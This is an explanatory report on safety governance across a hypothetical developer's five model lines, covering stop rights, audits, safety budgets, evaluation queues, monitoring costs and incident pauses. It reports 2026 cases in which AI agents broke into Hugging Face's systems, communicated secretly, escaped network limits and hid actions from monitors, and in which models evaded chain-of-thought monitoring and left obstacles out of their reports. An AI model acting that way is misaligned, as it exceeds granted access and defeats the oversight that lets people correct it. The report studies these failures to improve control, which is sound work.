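General's team might want to loosen the model's refusals. The head of Small might object because some apps built on Small pass their hardest questions to General, which would then answer questions Small is trained to refuse. General keeps its old refusals while the chief executive decides. Without that rule, General's team could make the change before the dispute was settled.

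The duty safety officer works for the chief risk officer, is on call day and night, and usually has to act before there is proof of danger. General earns $3.0 billion a year, so stopping it for a day costs at most about $8.2 million in revenue. Tarn has estimated that a severe incident at General would cost the public $1 billion. A one-day stop is therefore worthwhile if it has more than about a 0.8% (1 in 120) chance of preventing such an incident, and counting Tarn's own losses would lower that threshold.

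Most alarms at that level of suspicion will be false, and people tend to remember who caused an expensive interruption, so Tarn should promise in writing not to punish an officer for a stop made in good faith. Restarting a model should be harder than stopping it, so the executive who owns the risk must propose the restart and the chief risk officer must have a chance to block it. In an emergency withdrawal of Open, Tarn can only take down its own download page and warn users.

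### How an auditor would test the arrangement

An auditor can begin by matching Tarn's computing records against its decision records. Any version in use without a recorded decision has bypassed the table, whatever the written rules are. The auditor then examines how people used their rights over the year. These results are invented:

| What the auditor examines | Result | Possible meaning |
|---|---|---|
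| Overridden objections | The chief risk officer stopped 6 of 24 releases, and the board's committee overturned 5 of the stops | The right to stop has little effect, or the objections were weak |
| Exceptions to safeguards | 9 granted, 6 of them renewed at least twice | Tarn has in practice dropped some safeguards |
| Time for review | Usually 5 days, but 1 day for Frontier's last two releases | Launch dates are cutting short the most important reviews |
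| Rehearsal of a stop order | About two hours from fault to stop | Staff don't know who may act |

A record without any overridden objections wouldn't prove that the arrangement worked, because the officer might have learned not to object. The auditor should therefore check what the officer had received before release about faults that were discovered afterward. If Small's testers had found a fault and left it out of the file, the officer needs better access. If the officer had read about it and said nothing, the auditor should ask what the officer feared would happen.

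The auditor should rehearse a stop order without warning, using a test copy of a model so that customers lose nothing. Suppose the rehearsal at Tarn starts at 11 p.m. on a Saturday. The monitoring system raises an alert after 20 minutes, and the duty officer reads it 10 minutes later. The rules allow her to act alone, and the stop takes less than a minute, but she first spends 90 minutes trying to reach the chief executive.

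OpenAI's figures suggest that people may be the slowest part of stopping a model. Its monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Once someone gives the order, Control Room can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. Neither figure includes the time a manager needs to decide. Control Room is built into the systems that run the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team writing its own shutdown procedure.

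OpenAI's 2023 framework made the Preparedness team responsible for safety drills, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The 2025 version gave drills a lower priority so the company could concentrate on continuous attempts to break its safeguards. Those attempts are valuable, but they don't test whether a tired manager will give an unpopular order. After an agent got around its network restrictions in September 2026, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The halt is better evidence than a drill would be that OpenAI's leaders are willing to stop important work, though it doesn't show how fast they can do so.

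### What outside reviewers can see

Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed its policy's main procedures. The reviewer does not assess outcomes, so Anthropic could pass even if the right people signed a badly reasoned report.

External reviewers separately assess the reasoning in some Risk Reports. Anthropic must arrange a review when a report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. The trust can ask for a review at other times, and it must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving the report. It hopes the review will be finished before the board and the trust consider the report but doesn't yet require this, so a critical review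 could arrive after the decision.

Reports from staff can reveal an overridden objection sooner. In its July 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute found that only one of seven companies, OpenAI, had published its full whistleblowing policy. In its current policy, Anthropic promises protection from retaliation and quarterly updates to the board on reported violations.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that OpenAI chose good evaluators but that the terms fall short of the pledge. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. That commitment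 is weaker than the pledge, and thezvi thinks OpenAI may well have met it.

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether any model has tried to do so, and whether monitors would detect an attempt. OpenAI may remove confidential details from Apollo's two reports, but it may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

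According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will run two assessments of alignment and monitoring that focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. This work may show whether a safeguard is good enough, but it won't necessarily show whether someone warned against a release and was overruled.

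Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Head Topics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees OpenAI hasn't approved in advance.

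The lack of messages seriously limits any study of decision rights. A formal record might show that the Safety Advisory Group recommended a release, while the messages would show that a manager had pressed the group to change its mind the night before. OpenAI has good reasons to protect private conversations and trade secrets, but it could let one assessor read the messages about a few releases that the assessor chooses.

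California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general counts 80 incidents involving a loss of control and alleges that the company's culture puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI hasn't been found liable. If the case goes far enough, the state's lawyers could demand the internal messages that the assessors aren't allowed to read.

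## Dividing staff, computing power and monitoring between lines

The right to stop a model is of little use if nobody has the time or computing power to find out what is wrong with it. Tarn's five lines compete for the same computer chips, monitoring system and 60 assessors. Tarn has to decide which resources the lines should share, how much each line gets, and who pays.

### What to share and what to keep inside a line

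A shared service is a safety function, such as testing or monitoring, that several lines use. Sharing saves the most staff when people have to be on duty whether or not anything goes wrong. Watching for alerts day and night takes 168 hours a week. If each employee works 40 hours a week for 45 weeks a year, Tarn needs about five people to keep one person on duty at all times. Five lines with separate rotas would need about 24.

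Sharing works less well when the job depends on knowing the product. Suppose a central monitor detects Small deleting 4,000 files from a customer's account. Someone on Small's team may know that this customer's app deletes old invoices every Friday, while central staff would have to stop the task and ask. Anthropic gave a related reason for having a safety research team work closely with the staff who build its product safeguards: the researchers would quickly learn whether their methods worked.

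Independence matters most when a bad result would cost the line money, as when someone has to try to break Small's refusals.

| Function | Where it belongs | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights and isolating test environments | Shared | One weak point can expose every line on the same systems |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Shared | Specialists are scarce, and a line gains from a low score |
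| Monitoring day and night | Shared, but each line describes its normal use | Separate rotas are expensive |
| Training refusals and adjusting classifiers | Inside the line | Engineers need to know what customers legitimately ask for |
| Trying to break the safeguards | Shared | The line's engineers would be judging their own work |
| Checking customers | Inside the line, with central spot checks | Frontier's staff know its 400 customers, but also want to sell to them |

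Anthropic's policy includes a plan to collect logs of all critical AI development in one place and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a target date of 1 January 2027. An investigator could then notice that a model from one line had altered another line's training data, which they might miss if each line kept separate logs.

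Moving safety staff closer to other researchers can also weaken them. In 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. According to Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, OpenAI moved the remaining researchers into its wider research arm after the team's leaders resigned in May 2024. Despite the article's title, Holmes thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

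### What the European Code requires

Measure 8.2 of the European Commission's Code of Practice requires a developer's management bodies to oversee how the company allocates staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible for risk. These resources must be appropriate for the risks from its models. The measure sets no percentage and doesn't mention revenue. A developer would find it hard to defend giving a dangerous prototype a tiny safety budget on the grounds that it had no sales.

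Appendix 3.4 is more specific about evaluation teams. A team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the danger it is testing for. Evidence of this could be a PhD or equivalent research experience, a widely used test that the person designed, or three years of relevant work. The developer must give the team:

- access to the model, including, where appropriate, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards
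- information such as the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier results
- enough computing power for long tests, parallel tests and repeats
- engineering support to find bugs and refusals that make the model look less capable than it is
- enough time, for which the Code gives the example of at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.

Those 20 days have to cover designing or adapting the tests, fixing them and analysing the results, as well as running them.

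The Code also requires resources for tracking and reporting serious incidents. If a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, the developer normally has two days to send its first report. Tarn can't meet that deadline if everyone who could investigate is fully booked, which is one reason to keep some of its assessors' time free.

### Dividing a budget between two lines

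Suppose Tarn has 10 units of money to spend on safety work for Frontier and General. It spends a units on Frontier and b on General. In this invented example, which is separate from Tarn's earlier risk estimates, the remaining risk in points is:

40e^(−a/5) + 10e^(−b/5), where a + b = 10

Frontier starts with 40 points of risk and General with 10. Every 5 units assigned to a line reduce its remaining risk by about 63%, so the first units remove more risk than later ones.

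| Frontier's units | General's units | Frontier's risk | General's risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 1.5 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 14.7 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.4 | 10.0 | 15.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 14.7 | 3.7 | 18.4 |
| 2 | 8 | 26.8 | 2.0 | 28.8 |

The split in the last row roughly follows revenue, which is $0.9 billion a year for Frontier and $3.0 billion for General. It leaves almost twice as much risk as the best split.

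To find the best split, Tarn compares what a little more money would achieve in each line. At any point, extra spending reduces Frontier's risk at a rate of 8e^(−a/5) points per unit and General's at 2e^(−b/5). With an equal split, these rates are 2.9 and 0.7, so Tarn should move money to Frontier. It should keep doing so until the rates are equal:

8e^(−a/5) = 2e^(−b/5), so a − b = 5 × ln 4 ≈ 6.9

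Since a and b add up to 10, Frontier gets about 8.5 units and General about 1.5. Under this split, which follows the rule of equal marginal reductions, both rates are about 1.5 points per unit, and moving money in either direction would increase total risk.

Following the rule strictly can leave a line with nothing. If General had started with less than 5.4 points of risk, all 10 units would have gone to Frontier. Tarn should therefore pay for every line's required duties first and use the rule only for the remaining money.

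A safeguard that protects both lines can do better than any split of resources between them. Suppose each unit spent on a shared filter is 61% as effective in each line as a unit spent on that line alone. Spending all 10 units on the filter would then leave 14.8 points, almost the same as the best split. A more effective filter would leave fewer points, but a fault in it could affect both lines at once.

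### When the estimates are wrong

Some errors in these curves have little effect on risk. If safety spending on Frontier were only half as effective as Tarn's staff believed, the best split would be 9 and 1 instead of the 8.5 and 1.5 Tarn chose, but Tarn's risk would be less than 0.1 points above the lowest possible.

Mistaking which line is more dangerous is much worse. If General really started with 40 points and Frontier with 10, the same split would leave about 31 points. An equal split would leave 18.4 points whichever line was more dangerous.

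Suppose staff are 75% sure that Frontier is the dangerous one. The 8.5 and 1.5 split would then leave an average of about 19 points, slightly more than an equal split. The best split would be about 6.5 and 3.5, which would leave 17.5. If spending one unit on tests would tell Tarn for certain which line is dangerous, it could divide the other nine correctly and leave 16.3. Better measurement can therefore be worth paying for even when it leaves less money for safeguards.

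OpenAI made this kind of mistake when it underestimated the model behind the Hugging Face breach. Constantin quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying afterwards that with AI "you should expect the unexpected". If Tarn starts every new version with Tier 4 monitoring, it has to budget for that monitoring before anyone has estimated the version's risk.

### Waiting for one evaluation team

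More funding alone doesn't shorten the wait for an assessment if only a few people can do the work. Suppose one specialist team tests the hacking skills of models from all of Tarn's lines. Each assessment takes an average of 20 working days, so Tarn's plan for 12 full assessments a year would use 240 of the team's 250 working days and seems to fit.

Models don't become ready at even intervals, however. The simplest queueing model, called M/M/1, assumes one team, requests that arrive at random and assessments whose lengths vary at random. The average wait before an assessment starts is:

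wait = r / (1 − r) × average length of an assessment

Here r is the share of its time that the team is busy.

| Assessments a year | Team busy | Average wait, lengths vary | Average wait, always 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64% | 36 working days | 18 working days |
| 10 | 80% | 80 working days | 40 working days |
| 12 | 96% | 480 working days | 240 working days |

Two extra assessments a year increase the wait sixfold. The team loses working days when no model is ready to assess, and at 12 assessments a year it has only 10 spare days to catch up. If every assessment takes exactly 20 days, the wait is half as long because no unusually long assessment holds up the others.

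These waits are long-run averages. A team that started with no backlog would take years to approach an 80-day wait and decades to approach 480. The model also assumes that launches arrive at random, whereas Tarn can space some of them out. But its product teams may all want to release before the same conference, which would lengthen the queue. The model is more useful as a warning against planning to keep a team busy 96% of the time than as a forecast.

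At 12 assessments a year, adding a second team would cut the average wait from 480 days to 6 if either team could take the next request. With the same two teams, the wait would be about 18 days if each served only its own half of the requests. Each team would be free about half of the time and could use that time for repeat tests and incidents. Tarn could also remove some requests from the queue by using reduced assessments for models that closely resemble ones already assessed.

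Shorter assessments help for the same reason. If an average assessment took 10 days instead of 20, the wait with one team would be about 9 days. Automation may shorten some tests. Anthropic compared an automated system with outsiders who had competed for rewards to get past the company's biological weapons classifiers. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 combinations of question and classifier, and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the competitions had lasted weeks to months. Anthropic ran this comparison itself and covered only one kind of test, so the result doesn't show that a whole assessment could be sped up as much.

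### Who goes first

If Tarn gave priority to its biggest earners, Frontier and General, it would shift the delay to the two smaller lines, Open and Next, without reducing the average wait. Suppose each pair submits six of the 12 requests, and the team always takes a waiting request from Frontier or General first. With requests of varying length, Frontier and General would wait an average of 37 working days and Open and Next 923, but the overall average would still be 480.

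An unreleased version of Open does no harm to the public while it waits for assessment, provided nobody uses it, but 900 employees and their research agents already use Next. Tarn should give priority to models already in use, especially where tests have found a possible fault, and should restrict any model whose assessment is late. It could also move any request that has waited 60 days to the front of the queue. That would protect the smaller lines from occasional long waits, but if the team were busy 96% of the time, most requests would soon have waited more than 60 days.

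OpenAI had to set priorities in August 2026, when it required many research jobs to move to more secure systems before they could continue. It moved safety and alignment work first. On 28 August, it restarted its large frontier training run while temporarily holding back some smaller experimental runs. The large run had met the new requirements, so restarting it before the smaller ones was not necessarily unsafe. But a company that always restarted its largest project first could delay small experiments that might reveal problems in the next large model.

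If requests arrive faster than staff can handle them, no order of priority will clear the queue. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports, for example, that by spring 2026 the company's staff were producing reinforcement learning environments (the tasks and scoring systems used to train models) faster than its review system could check them. A person had to judge each environment that the automated checks flagged, and faulty environments started to accumulate.

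In April Anthropic stopped all changes to these environments for about a month. A central team rebuilt the system while the people who had made the environments tested and repaired their own. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and put them back only after repairs. Even so, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have. An overloaded team that works faster to clear a backlog risks making more of these mistakes.

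### What monitoring costs

In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring inference took roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference itself. Inference means running a model to produce output, which also happens during reinforcement learning. A task that needed 1,000 chip-hours would need about 1,200 with monitoring, although OpenAI said the percentage varied a lot between tasks.

The 20% is relative to the computing power used for the monitored work, not to OpenAI's total. If Tarn used half of its computing power for inference and monitored 30% of that, the same rate would add 3% to its total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not disclose how much of its computing it monitored. A spokesperson said the cost came from internal research and OpenAI wouldn't pass it on to customers. OpenAI later extended monitoring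 for misaligned behaviour to all customer use of GPT-6 Astra with tools, which it said had a "significant compute cost".

OpenAI monitors in stages to save computing power. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions and reasoning. The total computing power needed therefore depends heavily on how many harmless tasks reach the investigators.

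Suppose Tarn's first stage adds 4% to the cost of every task, and a full investigation costs as much as the task itself. If 16% of tasks go to an investigator, the total overhead is 20%. If only 2% do, it is 6%. A shared service can therefore save a lot of money by using product knowledge to avoid needless investigations. For example, Small's team could describe the weekly invoice deletions in advance so that the central system didn't investigate them every Friday. Central staff would have to check such exceptions, because an intruder might try to disguise an attack as one of these routine deletions.

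Monitoring also takes people. When OpenAI's system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Keeping one person from each team at work around the clock would take about 15 people, or fewer if some were on call from home.

### Moving staff when priorities change

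A fixed division of staff can become outdated within months. In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and employees were using many more autonomous agents. Anthropic temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features.

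Each team had to meet strict conditions before its members could return to their previous work, and most teams had met them by early summer. Such conditions protect the safety work from product managers who want their engineers back early. They also give the engineers a definite goal, which an open-ended transfer would not.

The transfer didn't prevent the incidents that Anthropic reported in July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests run by outside organisations. Anthropic acknowledged that its effort had missed evaluations, especially third-party ones. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they happened, but generally checked only a sample of records afterwards. The 150 engineers may still have prevented other incidents, but their number doesn't show whether Anthropic had put them where they would reduce risk the most.

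Companies also have to choose between safety projects. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed the first phase of an ambitious security project from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on many smaller security improvements, which it expected to reduce risk more. It had also come to doubt that the project's use of isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. Moving staff to the work expected to reduce risk more is close to the rule of equal marginal reductions. Anthropic published the delay and the reason for it, which made it easier for outsiders to see whether the postponed work was ever done.

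### OpenAI's 20% pledge

When OpenAI announced its superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to about six people familiar with the team, it never received anything close to this. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. Tech Brew later relayed a New Yorker report that the team had received only about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

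The promise was hard to enforce because it was unclear. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the final year. The promise also covered only computing power "secured to date", which meant as of 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units a year then and doubled its capacity every year, it would have had 800 in the fourth year. A promise of 20 units a year would have fallen from 20% of the total to 2.5%, and a promise of 5 units a year from 5% to 0.6%.

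OpenAI gave the superalignment team its share through the ordinary computing budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between reviews, but Kahn's sources said that leaders routinely refused the team's requests. The sources also said that Ilya Sutskever, one of the team's two leaders, stopped working at OpenAI after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and that no one else on the team had enough influence to argue for more computing power. But one source said the shortages had existed from the start.

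The sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or vested shares, but Jan Leike, the team's other leader, said publicly that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team of about 25 people in May 2024. A clearer promise would specify the share, the period, the type of chip and who may use it. For example, Tarn might reserve 10% of the chip-hours its clusters deliver each quarter for safety work, on the same chips that Frontier uses, and have its internal auditor publish the amount used.

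### Who should pay

Tarn can pay for shared safety work from a central budget, a levy on each line's revenue or a fee for each release. Suppose the work costs $240 million a year, or 5% of Tarn's revenue.

| Method | Who pays | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central budget | The parent, from the company's general funds | Money can go wherever risk is highest | Managers can bargain over it, and the parent can cut it |
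| 5% levy on revenue | General $150 million, Frontier $45 million, Small $40 million, Open $5 million, Next nothing | Predictable, and hard for one manager to avoid | Raises less when sales fall |
| $10 million fee per release | Small $120 million for 12 versions, the other lines $120 million for 12 | Teams see that assessments cost money | Discourages useful updates and misses prototypes |

The release fee would take 15% of Small's revenue. Its team could save money by combining several updates into one, even if this delayed a security fix. Next's team would pay nothing because Tarn never releases Next, although it needs constant monitoring. A fee based on staff time would be fairer, but teams would still have a reason to ask for fewer tests.

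A central budget avoids these problems, but how well it works depends on how managers compete for it. Scharfstein and Stein's *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (2000) models a chief executive who divides investment between two divisions. As in Tarn's risk example, the last dollar should ideally achieve as much in one division as in the other. Division managers can spend their time on productive work or on improving their job prospects elsewhere, for example by speaking at conferences. The manager of a weak division gives up less by neglecting productive work, because an hour of it produces less there.

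The chief executive may then have to offer that manager more to stay. Investors would rather pay the manager a higher salary than have the investment budget divided badly. But the chief executive could use that cash for other things, so he or she gives the manager a larger investment budget instead. The strong division therefore supports the weak one, which Scharfstein and Stein call a kind of "socialism". The problem is likely to be worst when the divisions differ greatly and the chief executive has little personal stake in the company's performance.

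In the model, this distortion is limited: the last dollar in the strong division can achieve at most 1 + γ/φ times as much as the last dollar in the weak one, where γ is the division manager's private benefit from each dollar of the division's output and φ is the chief executive's. If the two are equal, the limit is 2. If the same limit applied to Tarn's safety budget, Frontier would get 6.7 units instead of 8.5, and the remaining risk would rise from 14.7 to 15.6 points. That loss is modest compared with the loss from dividing the money by revenue, but nobody has tested the model on safety budgets.

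Some evidence supports the theory. Scharfstein (1998), in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II*, found that investment in conglomerates' divisions hardly responded to their opportunities, especially where top managers owned little of the company. Chevalier argued that comparisons between conglomerates' divisions and independent companies might reflect other differences between them. But a later study followed the same divisions as they left their conglomerates, and found that their investment responded less to opportunities before they left than after. *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources* suggests that central allocation may work better in companies with a relatively focused strategy. This may help AI developers, whose model lines are more alike than a conglomerate's divisions.

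Scharfstein and Stein also warn that people who control different resources may trade favours. If one Tarn executive allocated chips and another allocated assessors, the first could give General extra chips in return for support on another project, while the second moved General's tests forward. Putting one person in charge of both resources would prevent that exchange, but that person might know less about each than a specialist would.

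The best arrangement for Tarn is to fund safety through a levy on its model lines and divide the money according to risk. Each line would pay 5% of its previous year's revenue, so a sudden fall in sales after an incident wouldn't immediately reduce the safety budget. The chief risk officer would propose how to divide the money, and the board's risk committee would approve it. General would pay $150 million but wouldn't be entitled to that much testing, and Next would get the monitoring it needs even though it has earned no revenue. General's manager could challenge the risk estimates behind the division but couldn't withhold the levy.

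## Deciding which lines stop after an incident

When one of Tarn's models causes harm, the duty safety officer can withdraw it within minutes. Deciding what to do about the other four lines is harder. Stopping only the affected line may leave the same fault active in another, but stopping all five interrupts millions of people whose models may have nothing wrong with them.

### From the cause to the lines that share it

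A company can plan much of its response before an incident. *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) describes a four-stage plan that researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed for models already on the market: prepare, monitor and analyse, execute, and recover and follow up. During preparation, staff choose triggers, such as unusual patterns of use, and write down who will do what when one occurs.

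A company with several lines should include its prototypes in the plan. It also has to find out how far a fault extends:

1. Stop the version involved and keep its records.
2. Find out whether the cause lies in the weights, a safeguard, the infrastructure or a partner, meaning an outside company that tests, hosts or builds on the model. There may be more than one cause.
3. Search the inventory for every version that shares the cause.
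4. Stop or restrict those versions.
5. Set the conditions for restarting before anyone knows which lines will meet them.
6. Report the incident to the authorities and tell the people affected.

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos show why the second step matters. They share weights, so a dangerous tendency in those weights would be a reason to stop both. A fault in Fable's classifiers would not by itself be a reason to stop Mythos, which relies more on customer checks. Fable 5 passed some risky questions to Opus 4.8, so a failure of Opus 4.8's refusals would have been a reason to restrict Fable too.

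In the first hours after an incident, staff often won't know the cause, so they should stop or restrict every line that could plausibly share it and release each one as they rule out the connection. If they instead stopped one line and added others as evidence arrived, the fault would stay active longest in the lines nobody had examined.

### Tarn's stopping rules

Tarn has agreed in advance which lines each kind of cause will stop. The examples are invented.

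| Where the cause lies | Example | What must stop | Evidence needed to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | General deletes customers' files when it could archive them | General's work with files, and Small's until testers clear it, because Tarn distils Small from General | A corrected General passes tests based on the incident, and Small passes the same tests with its customers' prompts and tools |
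| Safeguard | The shared misuse classifier misses one type of hacking request | Frontier, General and Small, at least for requests about hacking | The repaired classifier catches the original requests and new variants from outside testers, and staff have searched past traffic for misuse |
| Infrastructure | The closed research environment lets a test run reach the internet | All use of Next, and training and testing in that environment for every line | People who didn't build the environment have tried to get a model out of it, and monitoring covers every run |
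| Partner | A testing firm leaves internet access on by mistake | Every line's tests at that firm, and similar tests elsewhere until the other firms have checked their settings | The firm demonstrates the corrected settings, and Tarn watches the first new tests as they happen |

After an infrastructure fault in the research environment, Tarn doesn't have to stop the products on sale if they run on separate systems. If they share systems with the research environment, Tarn has to stop them too.

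Next needs an additional rule because it can edit training code. If Next misbehaves, staff have to check everything it has changed since its last clean test and hold back any model they trained with the altered code. Open is the other exception, because Tarn can't stop the copies people have already downloaded.

### What OpenAI stopped after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, during tests of the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this activity to an internal research model that the company never intended to release and that was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. METR's separate investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, so the activity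 was not limited to a single unusual run.

OpenAI had already missed a chance to stop the model. In late May, an internal team noticed agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents caused an outage in a shared software service. The security team opened an incident on 5 July, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the service. The hacking tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had found a new way to communicate.

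That first response was too narrow because it treated the problem as only an infrastructure fault. The service did have faults, but the model also tended to look for them, and repairing the service didn't change that. The leaders handling the July incident didn't know how significant the agents' communication was. If the restart rule had required staff to explain the model's behaviour as well as repair the service, the tests might have stayed closed until somebody connected the two.

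The second response was much wider. After a security alert on 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the tests, and the next day it linked its agents to the breach. It quarantined the research model's weights and, as it explained in August, paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could access the internet. The pause was based on a shared cause, so it included models that had done nothing wrong but worked under similar conditions.

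OpenAI then restarted the work in stages. It fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way to execute code, and it reviewed the remaining workloads one by one. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while staff strengthened the research environments and extended monitoring. Safety and alignment work moved to the new environments first. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and work on customer-facing products continued.

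On 26 August, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run. It wanted to use smaller runs first to study the models' behaviour, check the safeguards and collect more evidence of alignment. Starting with smaller runs makes sense because a large run could produce a more capable model before anyone knew whether the new safeguards worked.

OpenAI also considered capability when it set the August restrictions, applying its strictest controls to cyber models and to Astra, which it already suspected of being Critical in cybersecurity. But the two-week pause applied to models "intended for deployment", which is a poor criterion after an incident caused mainly by a model that OpenAI didn't intend to deploy. This may have made little difference in practice, because OpenAI had restricted other research work separately.

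Leaving the products on sale is harder to judge, since GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident. The best argument for keeping Sol on sale is that customers used it with protections that the tests lacked. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and supporting software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same kind of test. This strongly supports treating the product differently from the test version. But OpenAI measured this after the incident, so it couldn't have relied on the result when it left Sol on sale in July.

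### The September pause

On 20 September, a research model in training got limited access to the internet through a configuration error. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's account of OpenAI's 18 November safety statement. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) confirms that training restarted on 1 October.

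OpenAI chose which models to pause based more on their capability than on whether they shared the cause of the incident. A less capable model in the same network could have used the same error, though it would have been less likely to find it. Stopping only the run involved would have repeated the mistake of early July, while stopping every model in the company would have halted a lot of work that was unlikely to cause harm. Capability was a reasonable guide for the first days, when OpenAI didn't know what else might be wrong. For the restart, OpenAI dealt with the shared cause by removing live internet access from frontier training altogether.

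Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it had fixed. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* adds that the agents also found a hidden way to communicate, and that OpenAI added checks for attempts to collaborate. The company built an offline collection of web material so that models could still practise finding information.

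This is better evidence than a repaired setting, but it came from OpenAI itself. On 22 October, three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, described further weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs.

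OpenAI plans to keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". It hasn't explained what those safeguards would have to achieve, so outsiders won't be able to tell whether OpenAI has met the condition. A required test score or a set number of months without an escape would be easier to check.

Chain-of-thought monitoring alone wouldn't be enough for such a condition, because a monitor that would have caught one model may miss the next. OpenAI concluded that its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the July breach. But according to the system card that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

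When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, it stopped a single product, which was appropriate for a fault that testers had found in one update. That would have been too narrow if the training that caused the fault also affected later versions. GPT-6.2 Astra tends to leave obstacles out of its reports, which is a reason to check for a shared cause, though nobody has shown that the two problems have the same origin.

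By November, OpenAI could connect a stop to its cause more systematically. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. Control Room gives each job an identity number and checks that the job still has permission each time it requests output from a model. If an investigation disproved an assumption in one safety case, staff could look for every job that relied on that assumption and stop those jobs together.

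Control Room also blocks all research requests if it fails. This protects against a model running unmonitored, but an ordinary outage then stops every research job, including safety work. Tarn could accept that for Next, but it would need a backup before adopting the same rule for a product that hospitals use.

### How Anthropic's stops compare

In July, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had gained access to the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests. Deciding what to stop by product name would have been awkward because the three models belonged to different lines and one wasn't a product. At the end of August, Anthropic reported that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that Anthropic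 later described stricter rules for evaluations and a temporary suspension of some tests with internet access.

Those stops matched the shared cause more closely than OpenAI's September pause did. Halting outside tests covered every model that might encounter the same configuration error, and pausing risky training environments extended the response beyond the partner. But this approach depends on identifying the cause correctly. If the models were unusually willing to continue after noticing that they had reached a real system, better settings would prevent the accident but leave that tendency in place. Anthropic would then also need to test the models' behaviour before giving them similar access elsewhere.

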